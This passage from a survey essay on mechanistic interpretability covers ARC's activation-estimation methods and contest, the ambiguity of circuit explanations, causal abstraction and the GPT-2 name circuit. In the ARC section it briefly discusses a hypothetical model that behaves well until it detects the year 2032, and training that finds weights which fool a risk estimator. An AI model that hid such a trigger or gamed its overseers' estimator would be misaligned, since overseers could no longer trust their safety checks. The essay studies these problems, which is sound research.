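which nobody needs to run the network to find out. The method carries the averages, the correlations between neurons and, if necessary, finer corrections to the bell curve from each layer to the next until it reaches the output. It presumes that anything it does not keep track of is unimportant, and in wide networks with random weights that is usually true.

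Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width, when the number of layers is fixed and fairly high precision is required. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomial functions. They also tested the method on networks 256 neurons wide that use the usual kind of neuron. It beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

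It did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Running the network that many times would almost certainly produce no such event.

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no features or circuits to find. The result shows that people can reason reliably about the unstructured part of a network, which the proofs could not handle. But training adds structure, and Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random networks. Jacob Hilton's team had earlier tested trained transformers with one to four layers in *Low probability estimation*. Methods that used the network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple sampling did, but worse than more sophisticated forms of sampling.

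### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on these methods. Contestants write a program that takes a network's random weights and estimates the average activation of each neuron in the last layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, and may have a language model write the program. The organisers said they expected the best programs to avoid sampling.

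In the first main round, the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and the organisers were wrong. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One contestant surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. That survey, jamesrahenry's *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), reports that four teams independently built the same set of 66,048 evenly spread inputs, which works better than random ones. The most inventive mechanistic entry reduced the error of ARC's method by 77%, but its error was still about eight times that of the evenly spread inputs.

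For the second round, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep so that mechanistic methods would be more competitive. The change was reasonable, since ARC's theory had already predicted that such methods do better in wide networks and worse in deep ones. But because the networks were shallower, a win by a mechanistic method would not show that the problem of depth had been solved. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026.

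The contest was a good test of how far a score can stand in for understanding. Two entries led the first round with errors so small that no published method could account for them. Several other contestants examined these entries in their write-ups, and recognised the scores as unusual because they knew roughly how well legitimate methods could do. The organisers then rescored the entries, and both scores disappeared from the leaderboard without a public explanation. Another contestant found that the program for counting arithmetic undercounted one operation, which roughly doubled the budget of anyone who used that operation. He reported that his own best score had depended on this.

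One entry was built around a component its author considered essential. When the author later removed it, the predictions changed only in the fifth significant figure, although the component had used 61% of the program's arithmetic. The score had not shown how little the component affected the predictions.

### Whether the human reader is still needed

At the end of *AlgZoo*, ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects most networks to contain structures far too complex for people to understand fully. It imagines explanations in a formal language that an algorithm would read, and these could be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, expect explanations to grow more slowly than networks, because a person has to read them.

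ARC is willing to give up intelligibility entirely for an individual network in exchange for a number that anyone can check. This position is consistent, and it may be the only one that works for large models. People would still understand the algorithm that calculates the number, just as an engineer can understand the equations in a program that calculates the load on a bridge without following every step of the calculation.

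So far, though, these checks have not replaced human judgement. People produced the explanations of the 10- and 32-parameter networks by looking at weights and noticing patterns. In the second round of ARC's competition, $80,000 goes to the programs with the best scores, and another $20,000 goes to the entry that most advances ARC's research, which people judge partly by reading a written account of it. ARC's judges warn in AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) that unhedged dubious claims will make them more sceptical of the rest of an account, and that they may skip some submissions.

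A deeper reason to keep a human reader is that sampling cannot confirm estimates of very rare events. At present, everyone can trust the scores of mechanistic estimates because sampling provides the right answer to compare them with. Wu and colleagues ran each of their networks on about 17 billion inputs to measure their method's accuracy. But ARC ultimately wants to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. Running a model 17 billion times cannot confirm an estimate of one in a trillion.

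Such an estimate also depends on the presumption that the explanation omits nothing important. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If the explanation omits the mechanism that detects the date, the estimate will be too low, and no practical number of samples will reveal the mistake. Training a model to lower the estimate could make this worse, because one way to lower it is to find weights for which the estimator is wrong. ARC recognizes this and wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training. Until someone can prove that an estimator has that property, the case for believing its estimates of rare events will have to rest on its record in cases that sampling can check, and on people understanding why it should also work in the others.

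## Networks small enough to list every candidate explanation

Proofs and estimates score one explanation at a time, so even when an explanation scores well, a quite different one might score just as well. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria in use rule out every alternative. Nobody can check this directly for a large network, because nobody can list all the alternatives. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

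### Two algorithms for exclusive-or

Their main example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms take different intermediate steps to the same answers:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A without B | B without A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
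| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms, though no test of outputs can. The experimenter runs the system on one input, replaces the value of one intermediate step with its value from a run on another input, and lets the computation finish. Suppose only B is true in the first run, and the replacement comes from a run where only A is true. In the first algorithm, "A or B" and "not both" are true in both runs, so swapping either one leaves the answer true. In the second, swapping "B without A" changes it from true to false, and because "A without B" was already false, the answer becomes false. If swapping some of a network's neurons this way changes its answer to false, those neurons can't hold either step of the first algorithm.

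Interventions can't distinguish between two descriptions that differ only in their labels. For example, XOR can be described as "A or B, but not both" or as "not (both or neither)". The second description replaces the step "A or B" with "neither", which is the same step with true and false exchanged. A neuron's activation isn't marked as true or false, so no experiment can favour one description over the other.

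### Counting the explanations that pass

Researchers usually look for a mechanism in one of two ways. In the first, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour after everything else is deleted, then work out what each neuron in it does. An interpretation passes if every neuron's value follows from the values of the neurons before it, as the proposed logic requires. In the second, "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and search for neurons that behave like its steps when their values are swapped for those from another input. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For each strategy, Méloux and colleagues accepted only explanations with perfect scores.

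Their example network has two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output. They also averaged the counts over a larger set of networks.

| What they counted | Example XOR network | Average over networks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that reproduce the behaviour | 85 | 52.3 |
| Interpretations of each circuit | 536 on average | 2,270 |
| Algorithms that pass the swap test | both of the two they tried | 2.7 |
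| Places where each algorithm fits | 159 for the two together | 2.8 |

Altogether, more than 45,000 explanations of six neurons passed. One circuit from another XOR network shows how a single set of neurons can have so many interpretations. Two neurons in its first layer are most active when neither input is true, less active when one is, and least active when both are. If a researcher sets the cut-off between true and false at −0.003, the first neuron computes "not both", and at 0.321 it computes "neither". The second neuron also has two possible cut-offs. In half of the circuit's 24 valid interpretations, the first neuron computes "not both" and the second "neither", and in the other half they swap functions.

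Part of this ambiguity comes from the language used for the explanations, which allowed each neuron only two values. With more values allowed, a single explanation, "this neuron tracks how many inputs are true", would cover both readings.

The number of algorithms is also less alarming on inspection. In the same network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed. Two of the four are "A or B, but not both" and a relabelled version of it, "not (both or neither)", located in the same neurons. The other two add an unnecessary final step. "A without B, or B without A" is not among the four. The swap test therefore narrowed down the algorithm rather well in this network, but it was worse at identifying the location, since either of two neurons could hold "A or B".

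As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions, which gives some hope for large models that have to do many things with the same neurons.

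Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A large network has so many possible circuits that the contributions of the parts in some different circuits must add up to nearly the same total, and a small difference in the total doesn't change the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits carried out identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. That multiplicity would be fairly harmless, because the explanation would stay the same even when the parts differed. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternative circuits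 are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

### Causal abstraction

The swap test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

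$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding intervention. "Run" gives the values of all the parts, and $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the algorithm's values. The two sides have to agree for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

One of their examples is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match, as with two squares and two circles, or if neither does, as with a square with a star and a circle with a triangle. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons hold $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. These are equal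 only if $x_1 = x_2$, so $\tau$ maps equal activations to "same".

In trained networks, the steps of an algorithm rarely correspond so neatly to neurons. A step might correspond to the sum of two activations but to neither alone. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. For example, they could replace $(h_1, h_2)$ with $(h_1 + h_2,\ h_1 - h_2)$, swap the first coordinate, and convert the result back. In a network trained on the pairs task, researchers could not match the algorithm to any sets of neurons directly, but they could after rotating the activations.

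### When the mapping does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be a rotation, or even linear. (A linear map only adds activations together after multiplying each by a fixed number.) Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ may be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, given five assumptions:

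- One could number all the possible inputs, as one could with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost always satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

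The second assumption matters most. If a layer's activations identify the exact input, a sufficiently complex $\phi$ can use them like keys to an enormous lookup table. It can recognise both inputs in a swap, look up the answer the algorithm would give, and output activations that make the network give that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. With linear maps on the pairs task, accuracy fell substantially in the network's third layer, which would normally suggest that the layer no longer held the intermediate decisions in usable form. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. The most complex map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

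They then used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to finish sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order in which the names appear. Only the larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size with a score of 100%, so a perfect score does not show that a network can do the task.

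However, the maps failed, as a lookup table would, when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on another. Testing an explanation on names its author didn't use is easy, and anyone can repeat the test, but somebody has to decide which new cases the explanation should cover.

### Restricting the mapping

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues build this restriction into their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a step of an algorithm in non-linear form, though small recurrent networks store sequences that way.

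Any competent person can check whether a map is linear, but the reason for requiring linearity is less secure. Whether networks store information linearly is a question of fact, and a researcher who searches only with linear maps can't find evidence that they don't. Sutter and colleagues noticed that linear maps became more successful during training roughly as the model's performance improved, while complex maps succeeded throughout. They felt that this favoured linear storage, but admitted that they could not justify this formally.

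Linear maps are not safe either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, taught one to control whether a language model continued with a singular or plural verb by swapping the *gender* of the subject, so that a woman took "are". English has no such rule, and the model did not follow one. To see how the trick works, suppose a layer holds gender as $g$ ($-1$ for a man, $1$ for a woman) and number as $n$ (negative for singular, positive for plural). A linear map can use the coordinates

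$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 1.5g.$$

For "the man", $g = -1$ and $n = -1$, so $z_2 = 0.5$. Swapping in $z_1 = 1$ from "the woman" and converting back gives $n = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2$, which is plural. The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to another that controls the output, although the model never connected them.

The same thing can happen with a hypothesis more plausible than the gender rule. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found a pair of directions in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to hold this carried digit, because swaps changed the model's answers by ten, as predicted. But deleting both directions only lowered accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model makes little use of the directions, even though they can control its answers. It isn't proof,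 because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion.

The ablation didn't depend on how natural carrying a one seems to people. Without it, that familiarity would probably have helped the explanation pass.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits, but simplicity depends on which operations count as basic. With AND, OR and NOT gates, "A or B, but not both" needs four gates and "A without B, or B without A" needs five. If "without" is also a gate, each needs three, so neither is simpler. Anyone can check these counts once the gates are chosen.

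Choosing the simplest explanation can also give the wrong answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper by Méloux and co-authors, describes a system in which two parts, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". Deleting either part leaves every output unchanged, so three circuits reproduce the behaviour: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the third but gives no reason to choose between the first two, because A and B play identical roles.

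Intervening on the network distinguishes the three explanations. If X is false and the experimenter forces A to be true, the output is true, but the explanation that mentions only B predicts false. Forcing B to be true refutes the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the largest of the three. More tests, rather than a preference for one kind of explanation, decided between the candidates in this case. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will do so.

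Geiger and colleagues give a better argument for simplicity. Suppose a network follows the pairs algorithm except on one input, where it answers wrongly. An exact description has to include the exception, but with the simpler description we can call the wrong answer a mistake. They suggest that attributing simpler algorithms to networks may also be more useful for prediction. If so, the case for a simpler description depends on how well it predicts new cases, which other people can check.

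### Accepting several explanations

The explanations Méloux and colleagues counted all had the same purpose and met the same standards, so different purposes don't account for why the explanations disagree. Still, a network may not need a single explanation. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

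Some of the disagreements have practical consequences. Either algorithm can be used to predict what an XOR network will output, but the two predict different results from the same swap, so a person who plans to edit the network can't treat them as interchangeable.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a compromise. Researchers first state which questions $q$ the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure an error $D$. The best explanation $e$ is then the one with the smallest average error,

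$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)\right].$$

Once these choices are fixed, finding the best explanation becomes an "objective inference problem". The choices depend on what people want, and a researcher could still make them so that a preferred explanation comes out best. As Douglas said of procedures in general, the judgement has moved to an earlier stage. Critics can at least see it there, and can object if the list of permitted explanations looks suspiciously short.

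### Testing against random networks

The position paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce.

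For a neural network, the equivalent of the salmon is a copy with random weights. Méloux and co-authors propose applying the same method to $B$ random copies and counting how many score at least as well as the trained network:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies score at least as high as the trained model, $p$ is 4/101, about 0.04. If the random copies all score 100%, as random Pythia models did with non-linear maps, $p$ is 1, and even a perfect score on the trained model provides no evidence.

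Probes are simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

The test on place names used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. A probe could predict about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude before the model's layers had processed the names. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained layers raised it slightly. So the model learned something about geography in its layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

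Calculating $p$ requires no judgment, but choosing the random copy does. In the geography test, the copies kept the trained representations of individual words and had random weights only in later layers. Copies with random word representations would have been easier to beat. The two controls test different things, so the position paper recommends that researchers report which one they used. Critics can then run another, usually with little effort.

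Passing the test shows only that an explanation does better than chance, so thousands of incompatible explanations could all pass. Méloux and co-authors therefore want researchers to report every explanation consistent with the evidence, with a measure of uncertainty. For the XOR network, that means more than 45,000 explanations. A full list would be accurate, but to make it readable someone would have to group the explanations and decide which differences matter. Researchers disagreed about the same decision when they debated whether the Clock and the Pizza were two algorithms or one.

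## A circuit in GPT-2 that picks the right name

When a network has too many parts for researchers to list every candidate explanation, they usually look for one circuit and test it. The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In that paper, Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, predicts the name of the person who receives a drink in a sentence.

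Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues measured the strength of this preference by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

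### From a repeated name to a prediction

GPT-2 keeps a list of numbers for each word of the text, and every layer adds something to these lists. An attention head is a part of a layer that carries information from earlier words to later ones. For word $i$ the head computes a query $q_i$, and for each word $j$ up to that point a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Leaving out a scaling factor, the attention that word $i$ gives to word $j$ is

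$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q_i\cdot k_m}},$$

and the head adds a transformed version of $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$ to the list for word $i$. Queries and keys therefore determine where information comes from, and values determine what it is. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

According to Wang and colleagues, the heads that matter for this task work in three steps:

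1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Others get there by a longer route. An earlier head has already marked the word after the first "John" as following that name, and these heads find the mark.
2. At the last word, "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and pick up the record. They change the queries of later heads so that these give less attention to John.
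3. Three later heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and raise its score. On average, 59% of their attention goes to Mary.

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced what one head sends to another with what it would have sent for a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far Mary's lead fell. To test what the heads do, they also simulated a name mover giving all its attention to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

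Two other heads in the circuit lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their job. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads. The explanation doesn't cover the layers of neurons between the attention layers, although the model can't do the task if all but the first of these neuron layers are removed.

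### Three tests and a prediction

To run the circuit alone, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Let $F(M)$ be the average lead in the whole model and $F(C)$ the average lead in the circuit.

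Their faithfulness test compares the two. The circuit's lead was about 3.10 against the model's 3.56, or 87%.

Faithfulness can't detect a missing duplicate, because either of two circuits that do the same job will pass. The completeness test therefore removes a set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the model, and requires

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

to stay small for every possible $K$. It stayed small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, the difference reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original lead. (That the two percentages match is a coincidence.) The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the sets that exposed this mixed heads from several classes in ways nobody could interpret.

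The minimality test checks whether any head is unnecessary. A head passes if removing it makes a difference after the researcher has removed a suitably chosen set of other heads. Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original lead.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's lead, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would rank higher, even though it is less complete.

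The explanation also passed a test of intelligibility. If the model finds the right name by suppressing the repeated one, repeating Mary as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. A sentence that mentioned John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the heads behave on these sentences.

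The three tests check which heads belong in the circuit, but not the explanation people remember, that these heads detect, suppress and copy names. A circuit could score 87% even if every description of its heads were wrong. The evidence for the explanation comes from separate experiments on individual heads and from the prediction about Mary. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, tests the descriptions too. For example, if a head is said to detect only whether a number is even, replacing its activation for one even number with its activation for any other should not change the output. The full method must treat every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

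### How the 87% moves

Two years later, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. They had reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
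| Ignore the word positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention John before Mary | Higher than with Mary first |
| Average the percentages for each sentence instead of dividing the averages | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific words, had a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured Mary more strongly than the whole model did.

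The last change in the table affects only how the results are averaged. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Averaging the percentages gives (75% + 200%)/2, or about 138%. Scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own lead is close to zero. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

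Other changes to the test alter what the circuit has to do. Replacing the other heads' activations with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Setting those heads to zero removes that information, so the circuit also has to work out that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues show the same effect in a tiny transformer whose workings were known because it had been compiled from a written program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters in the input. Swapping in activations from another input leaves the positions unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting it to zero deletes them, and the connection becomes essential. Three circuit-finding algorithms had appeared to fail on this transformer because their answers, based on swapping, were compared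 with a reference circuit based on zeroing. All three scored perfectly when the reference circuit was also based on swapping.

So anyone who follows the original method should get about 87%, but that figure depends on both the circuit and the method. Miller and colleagues sensibly ask researchers to state both.

### Stricter tests, and a comparison with chance

A score of 87% also has to be compared with something. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied formal statistical tests to six published circuits. The two circuits from compiled transformers passed the three strictest tests, and the name circuit failed all three.

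In the equivalence test, the circuit should do better than the model on 40% to 60% of the sentences. The name circuit did better on 24%. The result of this test can differ sharply from the faithfulness score, because the test measures how often the circuit does better, not by how much. A circuit whose lead was always 3.55 when the model's was 3.56 would be over 99% faithful but would fail the test, because it never did better. A circuit that was far too strong on half the sentences and far too weak on the other half would pass.

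The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model is still related to that of the whole model. The two were related, so some of the relevant information flows outside the circuit, as the completeness test had suggested.

Shi and colleagues' minimality test has the same name as Wang and colleagues' test but gave the opposite result. Shi and colleagues removed one connection at a time, leaving the rest of the circuit in place, and compared the effect with that of removing a randomly added connection, which presumably did nothing. For several of the circuit's connections, removal had no greater effect, and about 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

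Backup heads show how both results can be right. Suppose either of two heads can supply Mary's whole lead. Removing one changes nothing while the other remains, so Shi and colleagues' method would count it as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues' method lets the experimenter remove the other head first, which makes the remaining one indispensable. Someone who wants the shortest description of normal operation should prefer Shi and colleagues' stricter test, but someone who plans to disable the behaviour needs to know about the backups.

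The circuit did much better in comparisons with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. There is therefore strong evidence that Wang and colleagues found something real, but only weak evidence that they found all of it and nothing else.

### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

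Algorithms now automate much of what Wang and colleagues did by hand. They typically score each connection's importance and keep the highest-scoring ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares such algorithms on tasks, models and swapped inputs fixed in advance. Its final test for the name task uses names that don't appear in the public data.

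The benchmark defines faithfulness so that 0 means no better than a model with everything ablated and 1 means the same lead as the full model. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, one of its two main measures is

$$\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk,$$

which is zero if circuits of every size match the model. It penalises a circuit that outperforms the model as well as one that underperforms. The other measure rewards good performance, so it suits people who only want to find the parts that help. Earlier researchers had often mixed up these two aims.

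For the name task in GPT-2, the distances were as follows:

| How the circuit was found | Distance from the model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 |
| Fast approximation, ablating with averages | 0.29 |
| The same approximation, ablating with swapped activations | 0.03 |
| Exact effect of swapping each connection | 0.02 |

The choice of ablation still matters a great deal, partly because the benchmark itself tests circuits with swapped activations.

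Mueller and colleagues also tested a model trained to contain a known circuit for the same task. The exact method, which had done best on GPT-2, recovered this model's true connections less accurately than random scoring did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). They suspect that they gave this slow method too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses their combined effects. The method's high faithfulness score on GPT-2 didn't guarantee that it would find the right parts of another model.

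A second part of the benchmark involves searching a model for the steps of an algorithm. On the name task, the results supported the original explanation's claim that the suppressing heads carry separate signals for the repeated name's position and its identity. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition in which entrants did substantially better at this kind of search by using non-linear methods. That improvement calls for caution, because non-linear maps had also fitted Sutter and colleagues' untrained models.

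### Circuits that change with the sentences

Even when the search method is fixed, the circuit it finds can depend on the sentences used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this on three language models and three tasks, including the name task. They drew 100 new datasets from each original one by picking examples at random with replacement, then reran the search on each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either.

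The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared connections. Rewording the prompts gave an overlap of 0.80, so the choice of examples changed the circuit more than the wording did.

Some of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2, the exact effect of a typical connection varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size. Fast approximations of the effect varied more, often by more than their average size. The final step keeps connections that score above a threshold and discards the rest, so a tiny change in a score can produce a different circuit.

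In the larger Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven defensible settings produced circuits for the name task with between 3 and 12 connections. All of them disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of sentences, so ordinary tests would have rejected them anyway, which makes their instability less worrying. Méloux and colleagues also note that their measure treats all connections as equal, so the most important ones might stay the same while others change.

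*Certified Circuits* (2026) tackles this problem by seeking a guarantee that the circuit stays the same when the dataset changes within set limits.

### Circuits with proofs

All these tests use a finite number of inputs. In February 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, produced circuits that provably match a network on infinitely many. They feed the same input to the network $f_G$ and to a copy $f_C$ in which only the circuit is active. Verification software then tries to prove that

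$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a small distance of a given image. The search removes a part only if the proof still succeeds without it.

They tried this on four small image classifiers. All of the proved circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, compared with between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 16 neurons instead of 13, but each took about ten minutes to find instead of a third of a second.

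Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works for every ablation value that could arise from a given region of inputs. This partly answers Miller and colleagues, because researchers don't have to choose between zero and the average as the ablation value, though they still have to choose the region and the tolerance.

Their work also shows why "minimal" is ambiguous. Take a network that combines three parts by exclusive-or, where one part holds B and the other two each hold A. The two copies of A cancel, so the output is B. The circuit looks minimal because removing any single part gives a wrong answer, but removing both copies of A leaves a correct circuit with one part. A search that removes parts one at a time can therefore get stuck at three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions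 under which their guarantees have that property. But Shi and colleagues found that the ordinary score for GPT-2's name circuit moved both up and down as they removed connections, probably because some heads make the right answer less likely.

Verification software can't yet handle large language models, so nobody can apply the method to GPT-2's successors. The guarantee also covers only a list of neurons or filters, not a description of what they do.

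### Five questions about one circuit

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, an Oxford-led survey from November 2026, proposes that researchers judge every mechanistic claim on five dimensions. Researchers have known about the name circuit long enough to have some evidence on each.

| Dimension | Question | Evidence on the name task |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Fast approximations are noisier than exact effects |
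| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts explain? | 87% of the lead in the original test, with wide variation between sentences |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Automatic searches often return different circuits |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Better than random circuits, but fails strict tests |
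| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | The researchers' own prediction about repeating Mary |

The survey's terms don't always match earlier usage. What Wang and colleagues called faithfulness is closest to the survey's sufficiency score, which belongs under causal validity. The two works also use "completeness" for different experiments.

For human interpretability, the survey recommends measuring

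$$P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

on new inputs. If readers who had studied the name circuit predicted GPT-2's answers correctly 90% of the time and other readers managed 70%, the explanation would score 0.2. This would be a better test than the one with Mary, where the people making the prediction had spent months with the circuit and nobody measured how well other people would have guessed. It is also cheap compared with the proofs. The survey warns that the field has tended to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones, and, as Ptolemy's astronomy shows, a test of prediction can't correct that alone.

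### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

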